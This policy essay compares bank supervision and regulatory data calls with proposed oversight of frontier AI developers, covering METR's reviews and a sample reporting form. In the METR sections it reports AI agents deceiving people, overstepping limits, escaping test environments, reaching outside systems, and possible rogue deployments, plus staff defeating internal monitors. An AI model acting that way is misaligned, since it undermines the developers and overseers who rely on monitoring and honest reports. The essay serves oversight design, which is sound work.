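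Since late 2025 the Federal Reserve has made horizontal reviews much harder to start. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told staff to stop conducting them at large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decided that a particular review's benefits outweighed its costs. Aiken and Williams wrote the memo on October 29, and the Federal Reserve released it on November 18. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described the change as a presumption against horizontal reviews, which is a fair reading.

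The restriction remains in force. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) repeated it on April 21, when it replaced the earlier memo. The restriction applies to the global systemically important banks, whose failure could threaten the financial system, and to a second group of large and foreign banks. That second group had 173 institutions with $11 trillion in assets in June 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

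Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the wider changes as a way to focus on material financial risks, meaning those that could seriously damage a bank's finances. Newsday quoted her as arguing that this would strengthen the banking system while upholding transparency, accountability and fairness. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, welcomed the new principles in similar terms. Its members have an interest in lighter supervision, but the complaint about wasted effort may still be right, since examiners can spend months comparing committee minutes and procedures that have little bearing on whether a bank will fail.

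Neither memo explains why horizontal reviews needed limiting, but the conditions attached to them suggest two complaints. Examiners must now judge banks against supervisory expectations, not the best practice among their peers. When the best bank sets the standard, the standard rises whenever that bank improves, and other banks can fall short of a requirement that was never written down. Examiners must also give the banks the results in confidence, including how each compares with the others in the review.

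Both conditions would improve a horizontal review, and the ECB already works in much the same way. It published its expectations before it graded any bank, and Elderson told bankers in October 2025 that the good practices it collects are not new requirements and are not meant to keep raising standards. The Federal Reserve could have adopted both conditions without discouraging horizontal reviews.

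The argument for keeping horizontal reviews routine rests largely on the criticism supervisors faced after the 2008 crisis for studying banks one at a time. Wills's worry about officials growing too close to one firm also applies. The new test is hard to apply because a deputy director must estimate a review's benefit before it starts, and officials often run a review because they do not know how widespread a weakness is. The benefit will be hardest to estimate for dangers that are not yet visible, which a comparison might have uncovered early. Much depends on how generously the deputy director applies the test, which allows benefits to the stability of the whole financial system to count.

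The restriction also matters because the Federal Reserve has raised the threshold for formal criticism. Under the April memo, examiners can formally require a bank to correct a weakness on safety grounds only if the weakness has caused significant financial harm or would create a significant probability of such harm if uncorrected. Many of the 2,700 shortcomings the ECB identified, such as poorly defined responsibilities for climate risk, would probably not qualify. US examiners could still raise them as observations, which banks are free to ignore.

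## Can a thematic review be run on AI developers?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has come closer than anyone else to running a thematic review of AI developers. In early 2026 it asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same question, examined their unreleased models and published one report on all four. It had no legal power over any of them, so every step needed the companies' consent.

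METR (2025) had set out the plan in a progress report the previous November. METR would assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, at regular intervals and combine the results into a public judgment on whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR chose to examine the risk that a company's own AI agents might act against it. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or agreement.

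METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. These requests served the same purpose as a bank supervisor's questionnaire. METR then wrote a private report for each company, asked each company which non-public facts METR could disclose, and wrote the public report. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the report on May 19.

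METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, or what the agents were capable of, it used six benchmarks (sets of standard test tasks), eight open-ended challenges and information on how the companies used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did so on work where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

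To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private accounts and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

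The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models at the time still needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this reasoning had a good chance of noticing trouble. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A capable attacker could defeat them, as a METR employee had shown in March by attacking part of Anthropic's system, though METR thought current models would find this very hard.

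METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become more plausible in the following months.

Part of this warning soon proved apt. METR's examples of overstepping include breaking out of a test environment and using software flaws to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents did this between May and July, when they got into Hugging Face's systems. The incident involved the kind of behaviour METR had described as routine, though it was not a lasting rogue deployment.

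### How the pilot compares with a bank review

The ECB's 2022 climate review of banks, set beside METR's pilot, shows how much of the procedure METR reproduced.

| Step | ECB's climate review | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the firms | 107 large banks under its direct supervision and 79 smaller ones | Four companies that agreed to take part |
| Ask the questions | Core questions for every large bank, with extra ones for some | The same broad categories of information from each company |
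| Check the answers | Interviews and the credit files of selected clients | METR's own tests of internal models, and an attack on one company's monitoring |
| Judge the firms | Grades for each bank on a common scale | One public conclusion about the four companies together |
| Report back | Private letters listing about 25 shortcomings per large bank | A private report to each company |
| Publish | Sector results, without naming weak banks | Sector results, with each company approving the use of its non-public information |
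| Follow up | Deadlines, binding decisions and penalties | A tentative plan to repeat the exercise |

METR published three months after the assessment window opened, whereas the ECB needed ten months. The ECB had many more firms to examine and individual decisions to prepare for each, but the pilot shows that a small group of AI developers can be compared in about three months.

METR also had an advantage over bank examiners in checking what companies told it. It could give a company's model a task and watch what the model did, whereas an examiner who wants to know how a bank lends must reconstruct past decisions from files.

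METR had less evidence about the companies' controls. Its employee attacked the monitoring only at Anthropic, and METR relied largely on the other companies' own accounts of theirs. The ECB found that some banks had not put their written climate policies into effect, which suggests treating such accounts with caution.

The pilot differed most from a bank review in how it treated differences between the firms. METR reported that monitoring systems varied in quality, but a reader cannot tell which companies had poor ones. The ECB did not publicly name the weak banks either, but it knew which they were and could force them to improve. After METR's pilot, no official had a comparison of the four companies.

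### The price of consent

The pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve METR's industry report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required METR to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after reading their comments. But METR acknowledged that any company could withdraw, without public notice, at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.

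The option to leave silently matters even if no company used it, because outsiders cannot know whether the four named companies were the only ones to start. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and its departure would have made the industry look safer than it was. Companies that never joined leave a similar gap, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer appears among the participants.

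The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to the reader.

METR also depends on companies for future access. It wrote that the need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

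METR stands by its conclusions. These concessions would all tend to make the companies look better, so the first part of its main finding, that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, is more secure than the second, that they could not make one robust. The second part drew partly on METR's own tests, which no company could edit, but also on information the companies chose to supply.

METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. As of December 5, its home page listed no second report. METR's *Updates* lists a series of studies at single companies since the summer. A repeat may still be under way, but for now the only review of its kind describes the sector as of March, and METR had expected the picture to change within months.

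### Assessors inside the company

METR has since examined individual companies more deeply. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. A review with such access is called an embedded assessment. Amodei's essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cited the supervisors who work alongside bank staff as a precedent. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR this access. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

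The terms improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, under the old terms. They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot block METR's conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still remove non-public information.

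Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail how METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

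METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

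The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Studying one company doesn't help further here, but with the same internal data from OpenAI and Google, METR could have asked whether the whole sector was accelerating or Anthropic was unusual.

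The access showed that Anthropic's public reporting had blurred how close the speed-up was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly exceed that figure. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it would have reassured most readers more than the company's own figures did.

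METR could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. A company can therefore limit what assessors examine and what the public reads, even if it cannot veto the report.

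The assessors also had a potential conflict of interest. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all of this.

Parliament, like the public, has been unable to see the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was willing to accept the redactions in order to get the report, but backed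 a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

OpenAI has also given outside researchers access. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

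In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, regarded communicating with METR as part of the job and says OpenAI objected to how it was done.

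### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection in its title that applies to all these arrangements, and considers how to ensure that the results are useful. An assessor with a company laptop can read many documents and still have no reliable way to draw a conclusion about risk from them.

A thematic review of AI developers would be hard to run. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an assessor could prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers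 intend, may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

In METR's work on AI research, deeper access to a developer produced better evidence but not a precise measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of staff use of AI models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. By November, METR had internal data and interviews, which gave it much better evidence, but plausible values still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

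Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself, but her point still holds, because a test that only one team can perform at one company is of limited use in a thematic review.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, considers seven design questions: what an assessment covers, how assessors gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they may disclose, and whom they alert to a serious problem. It recommends that developers start now, covering at least how they monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether their models are aligned. It also recommends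 continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising an alarm.

Current arrangements fall short of a thematic review in several ways. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and produced a report and an accompanying review, both about the automation of AI research. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing power shows that an assessment's scope can change midway. The proposal also doesn't compare companies with each other. Even if every assessment followed these recommendations perfectly, officials would still need someone to ask every company the same questions.

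Cotra's doubts apply more to alignment than to monitoring or permissions. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a model is aligned, but an assessor can find out which of a company's agents its monitors cover and what an agent can access without permission. A first thematic review should therefore begin with monitoring and permissions.

METR's two monitoring exercises give some idea of how a thematic review might work. METR found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the weaknesses were similar, which is good reason to look for them at other leading companies. Finding shared weaknesses is the main purpose of a thematic review, and METR did this without a common score. The exercises can't show which company's monitoring is better, because they took place months apart, involved one person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, and covered only part of Anthropic's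 system.

### What legal power would add

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that the company cannot revoke. These objections are not equally strong. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Yet METR's judgment has been more independent than these ties would suggest. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it judged that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold.

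Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it looks. At the staffing rate of the November assessment, about a dozen people could have studied the same question at five companies at once. A full review would need to cover more than one question, and people with the right skills are scarce, but the number of staff needed is modest for a regulator.

Gyges is right about authority. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors omits that a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. A law could require every developer above a set size to take part, including those that would never volunteer, and prevent them from withdrawing silently. It could also let officials decide what the review covers. If METR had been acting for a regulator with these powers, Anthropic could have objected to the check on computing power but could not have dropped it on its own.

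Officials could also see evidence that is withheld from the public. Anthropic's concern about helping its competitors is a reason to keep evidence out of a published report, and bank supervisors keep information confidential for similar reasons. It is a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from every government, yet governments now see it only if a company chooses to share it. A regulator with the unredacted material might publish no more than METR did, but someone accountable to the public would have checked the reasoning.

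Legal power would also let a regulator compare companies. METR avoided this partly because it needed them to invite it back. A regulator would not need an invitation, so it could grade all of them on the same questions and tell each one privately where it stood. It could also return and insist on seeing repairs, as a bank supervisor can. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

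Compulsion could discourage the kind of voluntary cooperation that METR received. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration that led to the first monitoring exercise, and the companies told METR about incidents that they had not made public. People may volunteer less if a regulator can punish them for what they disclose, and a company that must answer a question may have its lawyers answer it as narrowly as they can. Firm confidentiality rules and protection for employees who speak to assessors would reduce this effect, though probably not remove it. A law also would not create the methods that Cotra finds missing. Officials would need METR's kind of expertise to know what to ask for and how to interpret the answers.

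Europe has begun to combine legal power with technical expertise, since METR already assists the EU's AI Office. But the duties that EU law places on developers apply mainly to models on the market, so a review of the agents they use internally might require a broader law.

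## What is a data call, and what should one ask AI developers?

US bank regulators use a data call to collect detailed accounts from about 4,500 banks every quarter, usually within 30 days, and can compare any bank's figures with the others'. By contrast, METR took about three months to examine four AI developers once. The data call works because regulators have settled in advance what each line of the form means, which day the figures describe and who is responsible for them. No government has yet settled those points for AI developers.

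### How a bank fills in the Call Report

Every US bank and savings association must file the Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income, usually called the Call Report. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators agree on common forms, writes the instructions. Under FFIEC (2023), the figures describe a bank at the close of business on the last day of the quarter. Each bank may choose its own cut-off time for the day's transactions, but the time must be reasonable and the bank must apply it consistently.

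The instruction book explains the form line by line and has a glossary for the harder accounting questions. If a bank and its regulator read a line differently, the regulator can insist on its own reading and make the bank amend earlier reports.

The form comes in three versions, and banks must report more items as they grow. Regulators generally measure a bank's size each June 30. A bank that crosses one of the main size thresholds must keep reporting the extra items until it has stayed below the threshold for four quarters in a row, so it gains little by shrinking briefly.

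The chief financial officer signs a declaration that the report is correct, and two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, also attest to it. The bank then sends the data to a central system that checks it automatically. Regulators publish these checks before the quarter ends, so banks can run them before submitting. A bank must fix an error, such as a total that does not match its parts. If a figure only looks unusual, the bank can keep it and explain why.

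The report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, or 35 for banks with several foreign offices, and regulators grant no extensions. The system rejects reports that it cannot process or that the bank has not properly checked. A bank that resubmits after the deadline may have to pay a penalty. Regulators can require an amended report if they later find a significant error. Banks generally keep their working papers for three years.

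Three agencies share the form: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025) estimates that the longest version takes about 86 hours a quarter and the shortest about 35. The agencies use the data to decide where examiners should look more closely. Most of it is public, so investors and rival banks can also spot unusual figures.

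Some banks complain that the form collects more than regulators need, and others that they still prepare parts of it by hand, according to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Request for Information* (2025). The law requires the agencies to review the form every five years and cut items that are no longer necessary. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, because officials find it easier to add questions than to remove them.

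### More detail, more often

The Federal Reserve requires much more from the largest banking groups, those with at least $100 billion in assets. They file a set of reports called FR Y-14, which the Federal Reserve uses in its stress tests to estimate how each bank would fare in a severe recession. The yearly report contains the bank's own projections of its losses and capital. The quarterly report covers its loans, securities and trading, and the monthly report covers individual mortgages and credit card accounts. The Federal Reserve does not publish any of this data, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*.

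A third form, FR 2052a, covers liquidity, a bank's ability to make payments when they are due. Depositors can withdraw their money within days, so a quarterly report would often arrive too late. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that 18 institutions file the form every business day and another 23 file it monthly.

| Form | Who files | What they report | How often | Estimated time per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
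| Call Report | About 4,500 banks and savings associations | Balance sheet, income and supporting details | Quarterly | 35 to 86 hours, depending on the version |
| FR Y-14 | 35 banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets | Projected losses, holdings and individual loans | Yearly, quarterly and monthly parts | 1,373 hours yearly, 1,865 quarterly, 1,049 monthly |
| FR 2052a | 41 large institutions | Cash and funding flowing in and out | Daily for 18, monthly for 23 | 221 hours daily, 121 monthly |

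More detailed data calls take much more staff time to answer. The most recent estimate for FR Y-14, in the Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), is 774,828 hours a year, or about 22,000 hours for each banking group, which is roughly 11 people working full time. Each daily filing of FR 2052a takes about 28 people a full working day.

Definitions still cause trouble after years of use. When the Federal Reserve revised FR Y-14 in May 2026, it reported a backlog of 89 unanswered questions from banks about the form, of which it had since answered 76. While a question is open, each bank must report according to its best understanding, so two banks may fill in the same line differently. In the same revision, the Federal Reserve told banks to assume, in one calculation, that they would need ten business days to close out a failed trading partner's positions. Without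 a common assumption, their results would not have been comparable.

The revision was also slow. The Federal Reserve proposed it in June 2024, and many of the changes take effect only on December 31, 2026. Banks need time to alter their systems, but an AI reporting form that took two and a half years to change would be out of date by the time it took effect.

### What Washington has asked of AI developers

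The US Commerce Department came close to a standing data call for AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered it to collect information from companies building the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent those companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, the bureau proposed quarterly reports in a Federal Register rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

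Under the proposal, a company would have had to report if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquired a computing cluster above a set speed, or planned to do either within six months. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. The company would first have emailed a short notification, due on the 15th of April, July, October or January. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers, and seven days to reply to any follow-up.

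The questions had to cover the company's training activities, who held the models' weights and how the company protected them, the results of red-team tests (attempts by a friendly team to find a model's flaws or provoke harmful behaviour), and other safety matters. All the answers would have been confidential.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among five companies, that would be 1,000 hours each, less than a twentieth of the time a large banking group spends on FR Y-14.

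The proposal had several parts of a bank form, including fixed dates, a deadline for corrections and a counting rule, but it had no executive sign-off or published error checks. It also let each company choose its own tests, so the bureau would have received red-team results it could not compare. Only training a model or buying computers would have triggered a notice, so a company would not have had to send one for putting an existing model to a riskier use inside its own systems.

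The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025. The order rested on the Defense Production Act, so if Congress keeps that act in force, a later administration could try again without a new AI law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, has completed a compulsory study of AI companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about cloud computing companies' investments in AI developers.

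In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of the developers' revenue or ownership, and in some cases a say in the developers' decisions. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power.

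The FTC could read terms that no outsider had seen, and it could compare the partnerships because it had questioned both sides of them. But the study took a year, described the deals as they stood when the companies answered, and dealt with competition, not safety. An order like this suits a single investigation better than ongoing monitoring.

### Two proposals for what to report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for safety reporting. Developers would report how they build and use their models, the risks and harms, and the measures to reduce them. Governments would receive all of this information. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. The reported harms would include near misses, which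 most databases of AI incidents leave out.

The proposal includes sample lists of what developers would report. For cybersecurity, a developer would report any incident in which its model found a new software flaw, and any evidence that a model could copy itself. For biology, it would report how much a model adds to what a person could already do without AI, which is a better measure of danger than a raw test score.

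However, most of the items are descriptions, so two developers could each describe their "monitoring procedures" fully and honestly without officials being able to tell which one monitors more. Kolt and colleagues also leave open when developers should report, and admit that safeguards and trade secrets are hard to separate, since a technique for controlling a model may also make the model more useful. Three of the ten contributors worked on the paper at or for Google DeepMind, which would have to file the reports.

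Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised California's law, proposed a narrower scheme in 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls for developers to file confidential federal reports on how far AI has taken over AI research. The timetable comes from US stock market rules for listed companies. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any material change in automation.

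Under ARI's scheme, the main figures companies report must be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used by AI agents working on their own. Company estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the agents have replaced, would only supplement these figures. Companies would also report in each filing what share of the agents' output a person had examined. The law would set the broad categories and leave the measurement rules to the regulator, which could change them more quickly.

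ARI was right to put auditable figures first. Even after weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A self-reported estimate on a quarterly form would be even less reliable. But the share of computing power used by AI agents is only a rough guide to how much of the research they do. One company's agents might use huge amounts on pointless experiments, while another's use very little to make a few decisions that set the direction of a whole project.

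ARI would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would close the gap left by the revenue tests in California and New York.

### A sample form

In the form below, the items on training follow the Commerce proposal, those on research automation and human review follow ARI, and those on breaches draw on Kolt and colleagues. Most items are counts or shares that a developer could calculate from its own logs. Unless the table gives another date, counts would cover the whole quarter, other figures would describe its last day, and all would be due 30 days after the quarter ends.

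| Field | Definition | Frequency | How to check it | Likeliest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Operations used so far to train the model that has taken the most, including later fine-tuning | Quarterly | Compare with records from the cloud provider or data centre | Split one run into several "separate" models |
| Planned training runs | Runs above a set size that the company expects to start within six months | Quarterly | Compare with later filings and chip orders | Call a firm plan "exploratory" |
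| Unreleased models in use | Every model that staff or agents use for work and the public cannot, with date of first use and purpose | Monthly | Compare with logs of which models the company's servers run | Describe a new model as an update to an old one |
| Strongest model's test results | Scores of the most capable internal model on tests that the regulator names, with fixed tools, attempts and computing budget | Quarterly, and when a stronger model replaces it | Rerun a random sample of tasks | Submit a weaker model or make little effort |
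| Use of computing power | Percentages spent on research, safety work, training and serving customers | Quarterly | Sample jobs from the computing schedule | Label ordinary research as safety work |
| Research by AI agents | Share of research computing power used by agents without a person approving each step | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Trace a sample of experiments to whoever started them | Have staff click "approve" without reading |
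| Human review | Share of agents' changes to code or training that a person examined before they took effect | Quarterly | Sample approvals and see how long each took | Approve changes in bulk |
| Monitoring coverage | Share of all agents' actions on company systems that a monitor checked within 24 hours | Monthly | Compare agents' logs with the monitor's logs, and plant test violations | Leave some teams' agents out of the total |
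| Unauthorised access by agents | Times an agent entered a system or used an account without permission, harmful or not, and how many records the company searched | Monthly | Search a sample of the same records again | Search little, or give agents very wide permissions |
| Access to model weights | Confirmed and suspected cases of unauthorised access to weights | Within days of discovery, with a quarterly total | Inspect security logs and commission a simulated attack | Leave suspicious events "under investigation" |

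The definitions matter more than the choice of fields. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions in a month and its monitors check 900,000 of them. The other 100,000 come from a research team whose agents run outside the usual system. The company should report that it monitors 90% of actions, but if the form doesn't define "agents", it could count only those on its main system and report 100%. The definition would have to include every agent that can act on company systems, whichever team runs it.

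Even an accurate report that a company monitors 90% of its agents' actions would not show how good the monitoring was, and METR's staff found ways past the monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The figure is still useful, because a company that monitors only half of its agents' actions clearly has a gap, and officials would know where to send inspectors.

Test results would be the hardest field to compare across companies, even with named tests, because scores depend so much on how well each company draws out its model's abilities. A regulator might therefore start with monitoring coverage, unauthorised access and the list of unreleased models, which companies can count now, and treat test scores as provisional.

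Automatic checks could catch many mistakes before an official reads a filing. Any model in the test results should also appear in the list of unreleased models, unless the public can already use it. A training run that a company announced in April should show up in a later filing, or the company should explain what happened to it. If the share of research done by agents doubles in a quarter while the share that people review stays at 100%, the system could prompt the company to explain how the reviewers kept up.

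### Wrong figures and how to deal with them

Bank regulators can often catch a false figure by comparing it with someone else's record. Borrowers have records of their loans, and when two large banks trade, each records the deal. No outside party has a matching record of what a developer's agents did. Computing power is the main exception, because a cloud company often owns the machines. The Commerce proposal would have required reports from both developers and the owners of large clusters, so officials could have compared them.

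To check the other fields, officials would need the right to inspect logs and rerun tests. Without inspection, differences between companies' answers would mostly reflect how carefully each company fills in the forms.

Many wrong figures would be honest mistakes, and the Call Report's process of rejecting, correcting and amending reports would deal with those. Persistent carelessness needs a penalty, such as the fine of about £44 million that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority imposed on Citigroup's UK businesses in November 2019 for weak controls over several years of returns. Requiring a named executive and some directors at each AI developer to sign the form would give them a personal reason to build proper controls. ARI would also penalise knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records, while protecting companies that find and correct their own errors in good faith.

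A harder problem is that a company can file accurate figures while avoiding tests or searches that might reveal problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage companies from testing rigorously. The best answer is to make the test or search itself compulsory. The sample form therefore includes a question about how many records a company searched for unauthorised access. A report of no cases would mean little if the company searched only 500 records, but much more if its search was as large as the one Anthropic ran after the OpenAI incident.

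Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence in lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting. ARI would ensure that no company is penalised solely for a truthful disclosure, but it rejects any wider immunity and would leave companies open to claims under state law. ARI's position is better as long as courts can distinguish the report from the event it describes. If a developer's agents damage a hospital's computers, the hospital should be able to sue whether or not the developer reported the damage, but reporting it should not add to the developer's punishment.

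### Would paperwork law exempt a form for a few companies?

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before they put identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies (US Code 2018). There are only about five leading US developers, so a form for them might seem to fall outside the act.

That is true only in a narrow case. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) counts everyone an agency addresses within any 12 months, plus any separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates that can be expected to receive the questions. AI developers often have several of these. The regulations also treat any reporting duty in a rule of general application as applying to ten or more persons, and presume the same when an agency questions all or most of an industry. A form sent to every frontier developer would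 meet both descriptions.

An agency could probably send a one-off order to a handful of named companies without approval. The FTC's 2024 orders, for example, went to five. A standing quarterly form would almost certainly need approval. The Commerce Department did not claim an exemption in 2024, although it thought the number of companies required to report could be as low as zero. It planned to use an approval it already held for surveys of defence-related industries.

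If an agency wrongly assumed that its form did not need federal approval, it could not penalise anyone for ignoring the form. Approval is slow but manageable. An agency normally takes public comments for 60 days, then sends the form to the budget office and allows another 30 days of comments. Bank regulators proposed two new lines for the Call Report in July 2025, and banks first had to fill them in for June 30, 2026, although part of that wait was for a related rule on capital. An AI regulator could shorten the process by getting approval for a broad set of questions and choosing among them each quarter.

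The act binds only federal agencies, so New York's AI office could issue a common form without asking Washington.

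## How can developers that measure themselves differently be compared?

Large banks calculate much of their own risk, and AI developers mostly test their own models. Two banks with identical investments can report different amounts of risk because they use different formulas, just as two developers with equally dangerous models can report different test scores. To detect these differences in method, bank supervisors gave many banks the same hypothetical portfolio and compared the risk each bank reported. Since the investments were identical, any difference had to come from the method.

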